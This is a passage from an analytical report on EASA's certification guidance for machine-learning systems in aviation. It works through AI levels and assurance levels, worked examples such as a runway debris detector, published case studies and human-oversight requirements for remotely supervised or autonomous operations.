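Other objectives limit some of the applicant's discretion at DAL D. The applicant may skip EXP-05, which calls for monitoring whether inputs are within the design conditions, but DA-02, which applies at every level, includes such monitoring in the minimum requirements to document. LM-02 requires every applicant to set acceptable levels of bias and variance, but LM-08, which requires showing that the model meets those levels, is discretionary at DAL D. An authority could reasonably question an applicant's decision to skip that check.

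The human factors objectives depend almost entirely on the AI level. In the 2023 draft of Issue 02, EASA described operational explainability as the cornerstone of AI-specific human factors from Level 1B, and reserved its material on teaming for Levels 2A and 2B. The one exception is EXP-19, which covers telling users about unsafe operating conditions in time and becomes discretionary below DAL C. This is a little surprising, since a pilot presumably wants such a warning at any assurance level.

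SRM-01 is the clearest case where both gradings affect one decision. The applicant decides whether the remaining gaps in learning assurance and explainability call for an extra layer of protection, such as a conventional backup. EASA expects the need for this protection to grow with the AI level and, separately, with the criticality of the constituent.

EASA has both raised and lowered the assurance levels at which its requirements start to apply. In Issue 01 (2021), it appears to have required monitors of inputs and outputs at every assurance level, but Issue 02 (2024) makes them optional at the lower ones. Verification of the data sets seems to have been optional at DAL C in 2021, but EASA expected it there by 2024.

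### A runway obstacle detector in four versions

A hypothetical system shows how the AI level and the assurance level combine. It uses a camera and a neural network, trained on labelled images, to detect loose objects on the runway, such as tyre fragments and dropped tools. In the first design, the system outlines the object on the pilots' display and sounds a tone. This is Level 1A, because the system only improves the pilots' information. A voice telling the pilots to brake would probably make it Level 1B. In the second design, the system applies the brakes automatically, and the pilots can release them at any time. This is Level 2A, because the division of tasks is fixed in advance.

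Each design comes in a slow and a fast variant. The slow one works only while the aeroplane taxis along the runway below 30 knots. In this example's safety assessment, its worst malfunction would damage a tyre or cause an unnecessary stop, which is a minor failure condition and leads to DAL D. The fast variant also works after landing, at up to 80 knots, where a missed object could burst a tyre and needless hard braking could injure cabin crew. That is a major failure condition, so the item is at DAL C. The fast variant's task is also harder, because the network has to detect the same tyre fragment from seven times as far away. At a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, stopping takes about 60 metres from 30 knots and 420 metres from 80.

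| Design | Slow variant, DAL D | Fast variant, DAL C |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only, 1A | Trustworthiness analysis; requirements and design domain; labelled data in three sets; tests of performance, stability and robustness; recording of data; existing cockpit rules for the display | Adds a generalisation bound, checks on bias, variance and repeatable training, proof that data and tests were complete, checks on each conversion, explanations for engineers, monitors of inputs and confidence, and a decision on extra protection |
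| Automatic braking, 2A | The evidence for the slow alert, plus explanations for pilots, feedback on the system's actions, and measures for errors and failures in shared work | The evidence for the fast alert, plus the same additions for pilots |

Outside the human factors block, about 53 objectives apply to each slow variant and 80 to each fast one. These counts exclude objectives for bought models, surrogate models and unsupervised learning, which this system does not use.

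For the slow alert, the developers collect images of runways with and without debris, set some aside for testing, and report how many objects the network misses. They also test the network with camera vibration and in fog. They do not have to show how well the results will hold for new images.

At DAL C, the completeness objectives are likely to take the most work. For DM-08 and LM-16, the developers must confirm that their data and tests covered the whole operational design domain (ODD), including difficult combinations of conditions, such as a dark fragment on wet asphalt against a low sun. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes this as a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

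Automatic braking at DAL D adds work on how pilots and the system interact. Pilots who feel the aeroplane slow down need to know at once that the system is braking, and why. The message "Braking, object ahead" and an outline of the object on the display may be enough. The developers must also decide what happens after a pilot releases the brakes. If the system has mistaken a shadow for an object and immediately brakes for it again, the override is nearly useless. Trials with pilots would test these design choices better than more runway images would.

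The slow braking system can therefore take control of an airliner's brakes without a bound on how well its network generalises, because the example's safety assessment found that the worst result is a damaged tyre or an unnecessary stop. If that finding is wrong, the table offers little protection, since the AI level does not restore the missing learning objectives.

The fast braking system needs both sets of additions, which overlap very little because one concerns the network and the other concerns the pilots. The same objective can also require more for one system than for another. Under DA-02, for example, the developers of the alert would set a limit on false alarms. The developers of the braking system would also have to specify how hard it may brake, how quickly a pilot can release it, and what it does if the camera fails at 80 knots.

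### Limits on criticality

EASA does not yet accept applications in every column of its table. For supervised learning, it excludes items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, and AL 1 to 3, because operational experience is limited and some methods are missing. Unsupervised learning has a tighter limit of IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5.

These limits affect aircraft and air traffic management differently. DAL C shares a column in the table with SWAL 2 and AL 3, but EASA accepts DAL C and excludes the other two. It does not explain the difference in its note on the limits. For now, then, the 25 or so most demanding objectives are optional for every acceptable item in air traffic management, and for all unsupervised learning. Aircraft items at DAL C are the only ones that EASA both accepts and expects to meet the full list, so experience with the hardest objectives will have to come mainly from aircraft.

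Research gives some support for stopping at DAL C. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers have shown machine learning can fit conventional development assurance up to that level for a few applications, including a network that classifies runway signs. Higher levels need dedicated methods.

EASA also does not let manufacturers use the architecture inside the constituent to justify a lower assurance level for an item, although *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes such reductions as a normal part of setting an assurance level. Without this ban, a manufacturer could build a level A function from a conventional item at level A and an independent neural network at level C. The network would then be within the limit, even though it contributed to a function whose failure could be catastrophic.

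The argument for the ban is fairly good. The lower level depends on the two items failing independently, and showing that they do requires knowing when the network fails. If the conventional obstacle sensor and the network both perform poorly in heavy rain, they provide much less protection than two independent items would. The drawback is that EASA also gives no credit to designs in which a simple, well-understood backup would catch most of the network's errors.

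A narrow class of systems may provide better evidence than the limits allow for. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compressed the decision tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems into neural networks. They then ran every entry in the tables through the networks and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if none applies.

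The networks were right for 99.65 per cent of entries in the horizontal system and 97.77 per cent in the vertical one, and the store corrected the rest. Together, the networks and store took up about 5 mebibytes in the horizontal system and 223 mebibytes in the vertical one, compared with 4 gibibytes for the researchers' baseline table. The researchers argue that the method meets, by construction, LM-04 and the objectives on requirements-based verification, because no errors remain on the grid of tabulated inputs.

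The guarantee covers only the points on the grid, but real aircraft also fly between them. A full version of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in each part of the simplified one. More importantly, the method needs a table that already contains the right answers. No such table exists for images of runway debris, so the method cannot work for the obstacle detector. For collision avoidance, though, EASA might one day have grounds to treat exhaustively checkable networks differently from others.

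### What the rule proposal keeps

The rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, seems to largely keep this arrangement. EASA bases the rulemaking on Issue 02 in the terms of reference, and its comments to Halldale indicate that the proposal retains both gradings and the initial cap on criticality.

The main change is that EASA would turn guidance into detailed specifications that apply across aviation. Ryan reports that a second proposal will then apply the general framework to each domain. Since DAL, SWAL and AL belong to different domains, EASA may have to decide at that second step whether DAL C and SWAL 2 should really be treated differently.

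The limit on A and B items is more likely to be relaxed in proposed Issue 03, because it is later and covers more techniques. Neither EASA's announcement of the draft nor the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* mentions an end to that limit, though the blog post describes a new way to lower an assurance level.

### A lower level for a net safety benefit

According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant reduce the required assurance level by one step by demonstrating that an AI-based system makes operations safer overall. Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a defined minimum. A dedicated EASA governance board would judge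 each case. These details come from the post's summary of the draft's opening chapters, and EASA may still change them.

In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA supports the premise but does not mention the reduction. It accepts that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, sometimes one that conventional methods could not achieve, but also insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

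The two statements are compatible if safety means the total number of accidents. Suppose a fleet's aircraft hit ten loose objects a year, and the fast braking system would prevent six of these strikes but cause one injury through needless braking. If a strike and an injury are about equally serious, the system would reduce the total by five events a year, so delaying it two years to reach DAL C would result in ten more events. A regulator who looked only at the system's own failures would count the injury but not the six prevented strikes.

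The weak point is the estimate of the benefit. An applicant can claim that the system prevents six strikes only if the network works as well on the fleet's runways as it did in the tests. For a supervised system, LM-04 and the completeness objectives supply much of the evidence for that. If EASA keeps the thresholds from Issue 02, however, moving from DAL C to DAL D makes these objectives optional. An applicant could then use the claimed benefit to avoid providing the evidence needed to establish it. The governance board could prevent this by asking for the generalisation evidence before it grants the reduction.

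A step from DAL B to DAL C would bring an item down to a level that EASA accepts today, so the proposal's effect depends on whether the limit applies before or after the reduction. If it applies after, applicants could use the net safety benefit to bring AI into functions with hazardous failure conditions. If it applies before, the proposal would for now help only applicants whose items are already at DAL C, or at the lower levels for air traffic management.

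A total also doesn't show whether the trade is fair, because the people the system injures may not be the people it would have saved. A passenger hurt by needless braking may not be consoled by the strikes avoided on other flights. Aviation already accepts some trades of this kind, but usually for equipment whose failures engineers can trace.

### Service experience and shadow operations

Operational data could supply some of the missing evidence. EASA says in Issue 02 that it will revisit its limits once the industry has more experience with machine learning. It also lists relevant service experience as a consideration under SRM-01. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft of Issue 03 allows for service experience and for shadow operations alongside normal flights.

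The braking system could run this way with its output disconnected from the brakes. A hundred aircraft that each land four times a day would complete 100,000 landings in 250 days. If the system never commanded needless braking in that time, and the landings were independent and typical, its rate of needless braking would be below about 3 in 100,000 landings, with 95 per cent confidence.

The same trial would reveal much less about missed objects, because debris is rare. If a loose object lies in the aircraft's path on one landing in 10,000, the trial would include about ten such objects. Even if the system found all ten, the data would support only a detection rate above about 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Someone would also have to inspect the runways separately to find any objects that both the pilots and the system missed.

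Shadow operations also have a gap related to the AI level, because they measure the network but not the pilots' reliance on it. Pilots in the trial look out of the window as they always have because the system does nothing for them, but they may look less carefully once it controls the brakes. Most of the human factors objectives would therefore still need simulator studies or supervised use. Real service experience does include this reliance, but it is gathered with passengers on board.

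### Whether authority counts twice

EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality, giving the example of a Level 1A application that turns out to be safety critical. One such application might be a network that estimates an airliner's speed from other sensors when ice blocks its airspeed probes. It would be at Level 1A because it only shows information to the pilots, but a wrong value with no warning could lead them to stall the aeroplane. Conversely, a network that controlled the cabin temperature without supervision would have far more authority, but its worst failure would only make the flight uncomfortable.

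Although the AI level and the assurance level are defined independently, the levels that real systems receive may not be independent. A safety assessment classifies a failure by its effects, which depend partly on whether somebody notices the error and corrects it in time. Giving a system more authority often removes that person or makes them less attentive. It can also create new failures. For example, if the braking system can apply the brakes itself, an error can throw someone to the cabin floor, which could not happen if the system only issued alerts.

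A simple calculation separates the two influences. Let m be the share of objects that the network misses, and q the share of those misses that the pilots catch for themselves. The share of objects the aircraft hits is then

m × (1 − q)

With the alert, the network might miss 1 per cent of objects and the pilots, still watching the runway, might catch 90 per cent of those. The aircraft would hit one object in 1,000. If automatic braking made the pilots less watchful and they caught only half, it would hit one in 200. To get back to one in 1,000, the developers could improve the network until it missed only 0.2 per cent, or find a way to keep the pilots as watchful as before.

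EASA's gradings correspond roughly to those two remedies. The assurance level mostly governs evidence about m, and the AI level mostly governs work on q. Giving a system more authority can increase both requirements, because it certainly raises the AI level and may raise the severity of a failure. For example, if the slow alert at 1A and DAL D became an automatic braking system at 2A and DAL C, the applicant would move from the lightest of the four cases to the heaviest.

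Whether this is double counting depends on what the safety assessment assumed. If the assessors gave the pilots no credit for catching errors, the higher assurance level already compensates for the loss of a watchful crew, and the human factors work adds a safety margin that is not reflected in the severity class. If the assessors assumed that the pilots would catch most errors, there is no double counting, because the human factors work is needed to support that assumption.

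The more worrying error is to count the person's contribution without checking it. At Level 1A, a low assurance level may rest almost entirely on the belief that the pilots will notice a wrong output, yet this AI level has the fewest human factors objectives. Existing cockpit rules and ET-02, which covers over-reliance, provide some protection, but an applicant could still assume that pilots catch 90 per cent of errors without measuring how many they catch.

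### One scale or two

A single scale based on severity would have clear advantages. Engineers already know how to use one, and an applicant would face stricter requirements because of a system's authority only where that authority makes harm worse. A conventional autoland system has a lot of authority and no AI level, and the severity of its failures has been enough to set its development assurance. A single scale would also remove the incentive to argue over whether a system is at level 2A or 2B when its worst failure is the same in either case.

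EASA itself comes close to a single scale for the AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, because the qualification a tool needs depends on both human checking and the harm an error could cause. According to its 2026 paper, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

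This works for tools because an organisation can require an independent check and see that it took place. In a cockpit, the check relies on a pilot's attention over a few seconds, and a severity class doesn't indicate whether the pilot had enough time or information to make it. The class is also a poor guide to which safeguard is needed. An airspeed estimator and an automatic brake could both need DAL C, but the estimator needs a prominent warning of uncertainty and the brake needs a reliable way to release it.

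Combining the AI level and the assurance level into one score would be worse still. If the score were their sum, the unsupervised cabin temperature controller might score as highly as the airspeed estimator. Then either the controller's developers would have to gather more evidence than the possible harm justifies, or the estimator's developers would not have to gather enough.

The case for two scales is therefore stronger, provided that applicants connect them. In its paper, EASA asks for assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system, which offers a possible basis for connecting them. Reliance links the two scales, but neither measures it directly. A controller who accepts nearly every suggestion from a Level 1B tool may rely on it more than a pilot relies on a Level 2A system.

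Objective SA-03 in Issue 02 could already make the connection. Under this objective, applicants at every assurance level set target values and thresholds for checking in service whether the design assumptions hold. An applicant who assumed that pilots would catch 90 per cent of missed objects could make that figure one of the targets. If pilots caught only half, the applicant would have to improve the pilots' role or reconsider the severity of a failure, and with it the assurance level.

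## Applications taken through the scheme

While writing its guidance, EASA tried the objectives on example systems from several parts of aviation and published the results in Annex 2 of Issue 02. It wanted to know whether the objectives and the suggested ways of meeting them were practical, and did not expect any example to satisfy every objective. Four of the examples show how far the work had progressed by 2024.

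| Case | Function | AI level | Assurance level | Results given in the annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daedalean's visual landing guidance | Shows pilots where they are relative to the runway | 1A | Not stated; failures up to hazardous | None; EASA refers to separate reports |
| Boeing's automatic taxiing | Follows taxi instructions and steers the aircraft | 2A | Not stated | None |
| Proxima, a virtual co-pilot | Shares the work of flying an airliner with a single pilot | 2B | Not stated | None; the system is invented |
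| Eurocontrol's trajectory prediction | Estimates how fast aircraft will climb and descend | 1A | SWAL 4 | Comparisons on three days of traffic |

### Daedalean's visual landing guidance

Daedalean has built and flown a system similar to the runway detector in earlier examples. It is for general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, and works by day in clear weather with one camera in the aircraft's nose. Ordinary software prepares each image, a neural network locates the four corners of the runway, and more ordinary software combines successive results to estimate the aircraft's position. The display then shows how far the aircraft is from the ideal approach path, much as a radio-based landing system would. EASA classifies this as Level 1A because the system gives the pilot information but no suggestions. Connecting it to an autopilot would raise the level, but Daedalean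 did not flight-test that version.

The operational domain (OD) covers altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The operational design domain (ODD) adds the brightness and contrast of the network's input images, which measure 512 by 512 pixels. EASA names these parameters but gives no ranges for them.

The data work is the most convincing part of the case. Reviewers checked the labels by acceptance sampling, inspecting a random sample from each batch and rejecting the batch if the sample contained too many errors. The developers took account of runways and landings when dividing the images, so that the test would include runways the network had not seen. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until testing began, so the developers could not tune the network to it. The developers also retrained the network on different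 subsets of the images to check that no small group of images had determined the result.

Daedalean and its partners met other objectives only partly. They did not write out the full requirements for the constituent (DA-02) or for data quality (DA-04), although EASA says a real application would need both. For robustness, EASA cites saliency maps and an analysis of how errors in the network would affect the position estimate. These help engineers understand a failure, but they do not measure how often glare or haze would cause one. The flight tests ran on uncertified commercial hardware, so the implementation objectives were planned for but not met.

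EASA nevertheless considers that the objectives for this system "can be fully covered", so it identifies no extra layer of protection under SRM-01. This forecast is optimistic for a system that can contribute to hazardous failure conditions. On an airliner, contributing to such conditions would usually put the network outside EASA's initial limits. The required assurance level may be lower for a small aircraft, but EASA does not name one. As its main protection, the system switches off its guidance when an image looks unfamiliar or the estimated uncertainty is high, which works only if the system detects the cases it handles badly.

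The case is also weak evidence that another company could follow the guidance, because Daedalean had helped design the method it was applying (Aviation Week, *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*).

### Boeing's automatic taxiing

Boeing's experimental system taxis an airliner between the runway and the gate. It receives the taxi clearance by radio, reads it back to the controller and plans a route on the airport map. The pilots confirm the route and activate the system, which then operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel. The system detects obstacles with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and then stops, follows them or goes around them. Boeing plans to add cameras to identify the obstacles.

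Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for the functional analysis. Engineers first draw the operation as a set of feedback loops, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back. They then look for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as releasing the brakes while another aircraft crosses ahead, work out what could cause them, and derive requirements from those causes. Boeing's preliminary diagram has seven controllers, including air traffic control, the pilots, the airline staff who load the maps and the aircraft's existing control systems.

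The AI level was harder to assign. The pilots can override the system at any time, and its tasks do not change during operation, which fits Level 2A. However, it reads clearances back to the controller without asking the pilots first. EASA acknowledges in the published case that this gives the system authority of its own and matches the description of Level 2B. EASA still places the system at 2A, reasoning that a system should have the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few features of a higher level should not move it up.

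This reasoning conflicts with EASA's classification procedure, which assigns the highest applicable level. The choice between Levels 2A and 2B matters because most of the teaming objectives start at 2B. Level 2A can reasonably be defended, since a readback doesn't move any aircraft and the controller can correct it. But a best-fit rule would let an applicant offset one important feature with several harmless ones.

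Changes of clearance may matter more than readbacks. In Boeing's list of responsibilities, the system asks the pilots to approve a route before following it. In the example scenario at Seattle-Tacoma airport, the system also adjusts the route when ground control changes the clearance during taxiing. For that adjustment, EASA mentions only the pilots' general ability to monitor and override. If the aircraft followed the new route without approval, the system would have both made a decision and carried it out.

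EASA gives no failure conditions, assurance level, ODD, training data or results for this system. The only operating limits it mentions are left to the pilots, who decide whether conditions suit automatic taxiing. Boeing had addressed the objectives on users, tasks, functions and classification, and EASA expected to publish more when their research contract ended.

### Proxima, an invented co-pilot

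EASA's Level 2B case, Proxima, is a hypothetical system that would let one pilot fly a large airliner with support comparable to that of a second crew member. A task force of EASA's scientific committee devised it because, according to EASA, most industry proposals were for Level 1 and there was no compelling Level 2 example outside research.

In the main scenario, an aircraft descending towards Frankfurt loses its autopilot and the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima can configure the aircraft, enter the route into the flight management system, talk to air traffic control and deal with the failure. It adjusts its help to the pilot's workload, which it might estimate from speech, eye movements, grip on the controls, sweat or brain activity. EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B because it shares goals with the pilot, uses natural language, and can reallocate tasks in real time and make decisions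 that the pilot can override.

The case illustrates the level but hardly tests the guidance. It includes no safety assessment, ODD, data or results, and EASA describes the expected benefit in exactly the same words it uses for a much simpler tool that suggests radio frequencies. The safety assessment would probably have been the hardest part. Proxima identifies and manages failures while the only pilot is busy, so a wrong diagnosis could easily have hazardous effects. It is also supposed to detect when the pilot is incapacitated, and then nobody on board could exercise the oversight that defines Level 2.

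### Trajectory prediction for air traffic management

Eurocontrol's Network Manager balances air traffic against capacity across Europe. On a normal day with 30,000 flights, it predicts roughly 300 million trajectories, each giving an aircraft's position and height over time. It recalculates them whenever a flight plan changes or an aircraft departs from its predicted path. A neural network replaces the software that estimates climb and descent rates. EASA classifies the neural network as Level 1A because it only makes the trajectory more precise, and several steps separate that trajectory from any decision.

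This is the only one of the four cases with a stated assurance level, SWAL 4, and the only one with measured results in the annex. Eurocontrol worked from the 2021 objectives in Issue 01, which are numbered differently from those in Issue 02. The training data came from an archive of flights between January 2018 and September 2020, combined with weather forecasts. The engineers compared about 40 candidate inputs and trained the network on ten, including the aircraft type, the operator, and the coordinates of the departure and destination airports. The network has six hidden layers and about half a million weights.

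EASA treats the data as complete and accurate, but several details would prompt questions from an assessor:

- Eurocontrol reportedly removed every sample with a climb rate above 1,000 feet per minute as unrealistic, and lost only 0.1 per cent of 400 million samples. Airliners often climb at twice that rate, so the published threshold or its unit is almost certainly wrong.
- It also removed flights that climb and descend several times, because they made the model worse. If such flights still occur in service, the network will have to make predictions for a kind of flight it never learned from.
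- It chose 5 per cent of the samples at random for testing. EASA does not say whether samples from the same flight stayed together. If they did not, the test set overlaps with the training set in substance, because Eurocontrol had smoothed the climb rates by averaging five neighbouring values.
- EASA gives the size of the test set as 25 million samples, but 5 per cent of the 370 million in the data set is 18.5 million.

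The network predicted the recorded climb rates more accurately than the existing method did. Eurocontrol also replayed three days of traffic to see the effect on the whole air traffic network, using a measure that EASA does not define.

| Day replayed | Improvement in the average | Improvement in the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | 5.54% | 10.71% |
| 10 August 2020 | 6.06% | 10.98% |
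| 18 December 2020 | 4.60% | 8.48% |

Only the December day is later than the training data, and it shows the smallest improvement. Three days are too few to establish a trend, especially in a year when the pandemic disrupted traffic, but a network that did slightly worse on new data would produce this pattern. The December figure is therefore the best guide to performance in service.

The network's robustness had not been settled, because Eurocontrol had not yet tested how it responds to an unknown airport or aircraft type. EASA also reports no generalisation bound, which Issue 02 leaves optional at SWAL 4. The safety argument relies instead on ordinary software that checks each prediction and returns to the older calculation if the result looks wrong, which is sound because the older system is proven.

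Eurocontrol also made a much weaker supporting assumption, that consecutive wrong predictions for different flights "cannot occur" by design because testing would reveal them first. But predictions could be wrong in similar ways for every flight by a new aircraft type. If those errors were plausible enough to pass the checks, the older calculation would never take over.

### The DLR collision avoidance study

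Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried to apply part of Issue 02 without EASA's involvement. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, they worked on seven objectives, from listing the end users to describing the model's architecture. Their test system was PyCASX, which uses one neural network for vertical collision avoidance and another for horizontal. They broke five of the objectives into 11 requirements and judged that they had fully met eight and partly met three.

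The study shows how an OD becomes an ODD. PyCASX is meant for aeroplanes flying between 10,000 and 66,000 feet that broadcast their positions. The vertical network needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitudes. If each can climb or descend at 5,000 feet per minute and the network looks 60 seconds ahead, they can close a gap of at most 10,000 feet. The ODD therefore includes a height difference of up to 10,000 feet in either direction, a parameter that does not appear in the OD.

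EASA does not make clear whether the OD should follow aviation practice alone or may borrow from other industries, so the researchers adapted a tabular format from the car industry. EASA also does not make clear whether developers may derive an ODD from data they have already collected. The researchers derived theirs only from the system's functions and requirements. A developer who chose differently could produce a different ODD for the same system and still claim to follow the guidance.

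The MLEAP project defined an ODD with six parameters for a collision avoidance system similar to the DLR's, whose ODD for the vertical network alone has 16. The MLEAP ODD does not specify the type of aircraft, so a data set could include helicopters, and a monitor built on that ODD would not flag one in flight. The DLR researchers conclude that the MLEAP ODD fails EASA's requirements, partly because it has no distributions. Their own ODD gives distributions only for parameters with a fixed value, since the others depend on data they had not yet collected. This is one reason they rated DA-03 as partly met.

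Their format also cannot express conditions that depend on one another, such as a range that changes with the flight rules, or conditions that change over time. Two entries are unrealistic, because the ODD assumes perfect satellite positions and a pilot who reacts instantly. But in the researchers' concept of operations, pilots first decide whether the advised manoeuvre is safe. If that took five seconds at the maximum closing rate, the aircraft would lose more than 800 feet of separation. Writing the assumption down at least lets an assessor challenge it, which is much of the purpose of an ODD.

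### SafeOPS and the prediction of go-arounds

SafeOPS, a European research project, developed a tool to warn controllers when an approaching aircraft is likely to go around. The warning would give them time to hold back a departure that might otherwise conflict with it. EASA published Issue 01 about halfway through the project, and Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) compared the finished work with Issue 01 in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. They suggested Level 1B for the tool but gave no assurance level.

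| Part of the guidance | Status in SafeOPS |
|---|---|
| Users, tasks and concept of operations | Largely met, through workshops with controllers |
| Safety assessment | Preliminary; the reliability of the model not studied |
| Requirements for the constituent | Partly met; safety, security and interfaces left out |
| Data quality requirements | Partly covered, without formal requirements |
| Explanations | Methods tested on individual predictions |
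| Security, ethics and extra protection | Not assessed |
| Implementation | Not attempted |

Beller and colleagues identified missing data quality requirements as the most important gap. The team had explored and cleaned its data, which came from airlines' flight recordings, aircraft position broadcasts and weather reports. But it had not stated in advance how good the data had to be, so nobody outside the team could verify that the data were good enough.

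Missed go-arounds are hard to find among the labels because only about three approaches in 1,000 end in a go-around. If the labelling program missed one go-around in ten, it would wrongly label 30 of the 300 go-arounds in 100,000 approaches as landings, and a reviewer would have to inspect more than 3,000 landing labels, on average, to find one mistake. The team instead compared its monthly totals with those of an air navigation service provider and checked a sample of the labelled go-arounds by eye. Together, these checks can reveal whether the program systematically misses go-arounds or labels landings as go-arounds, but the team had not set a maximum error rate for the labels.

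Go-arounds are so rare that a program that never predicted one would be right 99.7 per cent of the time, so the team measured precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of go-arounds the tool catches). The absence of a warning can be dangerous, because controllers might take it as a prediction that the aircraft will land and clear another aircraft for take-off. A warning can also cause harm, because cancelling a take-off clearance increases the risk that the departing aircraft runs off the runway.

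The team added seven guidelines to EASA's objectives. Most concern people, including guidelines to study the limits of human attention and to train controllers to interpret probabilities. Another is to specify how quickly the system must process live data, as SafeOPS had only processed data offline. The first guideline is to look for a solution without AI. Some controllers had said they would be happy with a fast, reliable signal that a go-around had already begun, because pilots fly the manoeuvre before they report it. Beller and colleagues still saw benefits in prediction, but accepted that such a signal would be easier to introduce.

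### What EASA has approved

In October 2024, Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). It is not established whether that certification took place, so this section gives no AI level or DAL for it.

Later publications suggest that the field was still at an early stage. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) describes technical and procedural barriers to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (DLR, February 2026) reported that no certification process was available for AI-based systems in aviation. Ryan's September 2026 article on EASA's AI programme mentions no approved system.

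None of this rules out an approval. A Level 1 system with minor failure conditions would not be safety-critical in the usual sense, and EASA can apply its guidance through project-specific certification documents, which might attract little attention. The 2022 special condition set requirements for a proposed neural network but did not approve one. It is equally unclear which systems are in certification now. Neither Boeing's research partnership with EASA nor Daedalean's flight tests amounted to an approval.

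Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries for its first "AI Olympics", held at its conference in Cologne in September 2026. One was FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would probably put the aid at Level 1B. Conference attendees voted for the medals, so a place in the final is weak evidence of whether a system could be certified.

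### Where the guidance was clear and where developers improvised

Developers had the least trouble with the descriptive objectives. Boeing, the DLR researchers and the SafeOPS team could all list users, divide up tasks and break a system into functions using methods they already knew. The instruction to keep training and test data apart was also clear, although Daedalean appears to have followed it more carefully than Eurocontrol.

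The teams had to decide for themselves what was sufficient to meet some objectives, because EASA does not say how many parameters make an ODD complete, how accurate labels must be or which tests establish robustness. That is reasonable for guidance that covers everything from cameras to traffic forecasts. But two competent teams can give very different answers, as happened with the two collision avoidance ODDs, and an applicant may not learn which answer is acceptable until late in the project.

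The AI level was easy to determine for systems that only inform or advise. Boeing's system was the only real one in Annex 2 to test the boundary between levels 2A and 2B, and its published classification did not follow the published procedure. EASA could remove the conflict by stating whether a minor function, such as a readback, can raise the level of a whole system.

EASA's AI levels and the aviation assurance levels have hardly been tested together. Both Level 2 cases stop before learning assurance, and the only case with a stated assurance level is at SWAL 4, the least demanding. The best evidence for the most demanding objectives comes from Daedalean, at Level 1A. No published case yet combines a system that acts by itself with the full evidence that EASA expects at DAL C.

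## Level 3 and oversight when the person is remote or absent

At Level 3, the person who works with the system is either remote (3A) or absent from the operation (3B). EASA defined both sub-levels in Issue 02 but set no objectives for them. Proposed Issue 03 is the first concept paper to address them, and EASA said when releasing it that such applications open the way to "novel types of operations".

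According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, the monitoring is done by an independent "operational oversight system" designed to emulate an attentive person. Remote oversight closely matches the definition of 3A. EASA presumably intends delegated oversight mainly for 3B, though a 3A design could also use it to decide when to call the supervisor.

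A company might fly air taxis without pilots over a city. Under remote oversight, one supervisor in a control room might oversee a dozen aircraft and receive no messages from most of them all day. Under delegated oversight, a second computer on each aircraft would check the route, height, battery charge and weather against what a supervisor would accept, and order a diversion by itself if something was wrong.

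### What Article 14 requires

EASA designed both arrangements to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The article reaches aviation through changes to the EU's aviation law. The European Commission's *Article 14* page provides the text and a short summary. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. People must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The table compares these requirements with the two forms of oversight.

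| Ability | Remote oversight | Delegated oversight with nobody present |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Between alerts, the supervisor knows only what the system reports | A machine monitors |
| Interpret | Possible if the alert explains the problem and leaves time to read it | People can interpret the records afterwards |
| Override | Possible for selected decisions, if the command arrives in time | The oversight system overrides; people can ground the fleet between flights |
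| Be aware of over-reliance | Difficult after long periods without an alert | This becomes a task for those who approved the oversight system |

Remote oversight fits the article fairly well, because a human can still intervene during the flight. According to the Commission's summary, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A manufacturer could argue from this that a highly autonomous aircraft needs only occasional intervention, but the same wording also supports the view that more autonomy calls for stronger oversight.

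Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the text, because a computer is not a natural person. The best argument for it is that the Commission's summary counts built-in safeguards among the oversight measures, and an oversight system is such a safeguard. But the first paragraph of the article requires that people can oversee the system during use, which suggests that the safeguards should help people and not replace them. The company could put someone in the control room to watch the whole fleet's oversight systems. That would probably satisfy the article, but a person would then be taking part in the operation, which would make it look much more like 3A than 3B.

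### A supervisor with twelve seconds

Remote oversight depends on alerts that arrive early enough. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong describes an air taxi over a dense city. A thunderstorm has closed its planned route, communications may have deteriorated, and another aircraft is entering the same corridor. Yi asks whether the onboard AI, a remote operator or air traffic control has the authority to decide what to do next.

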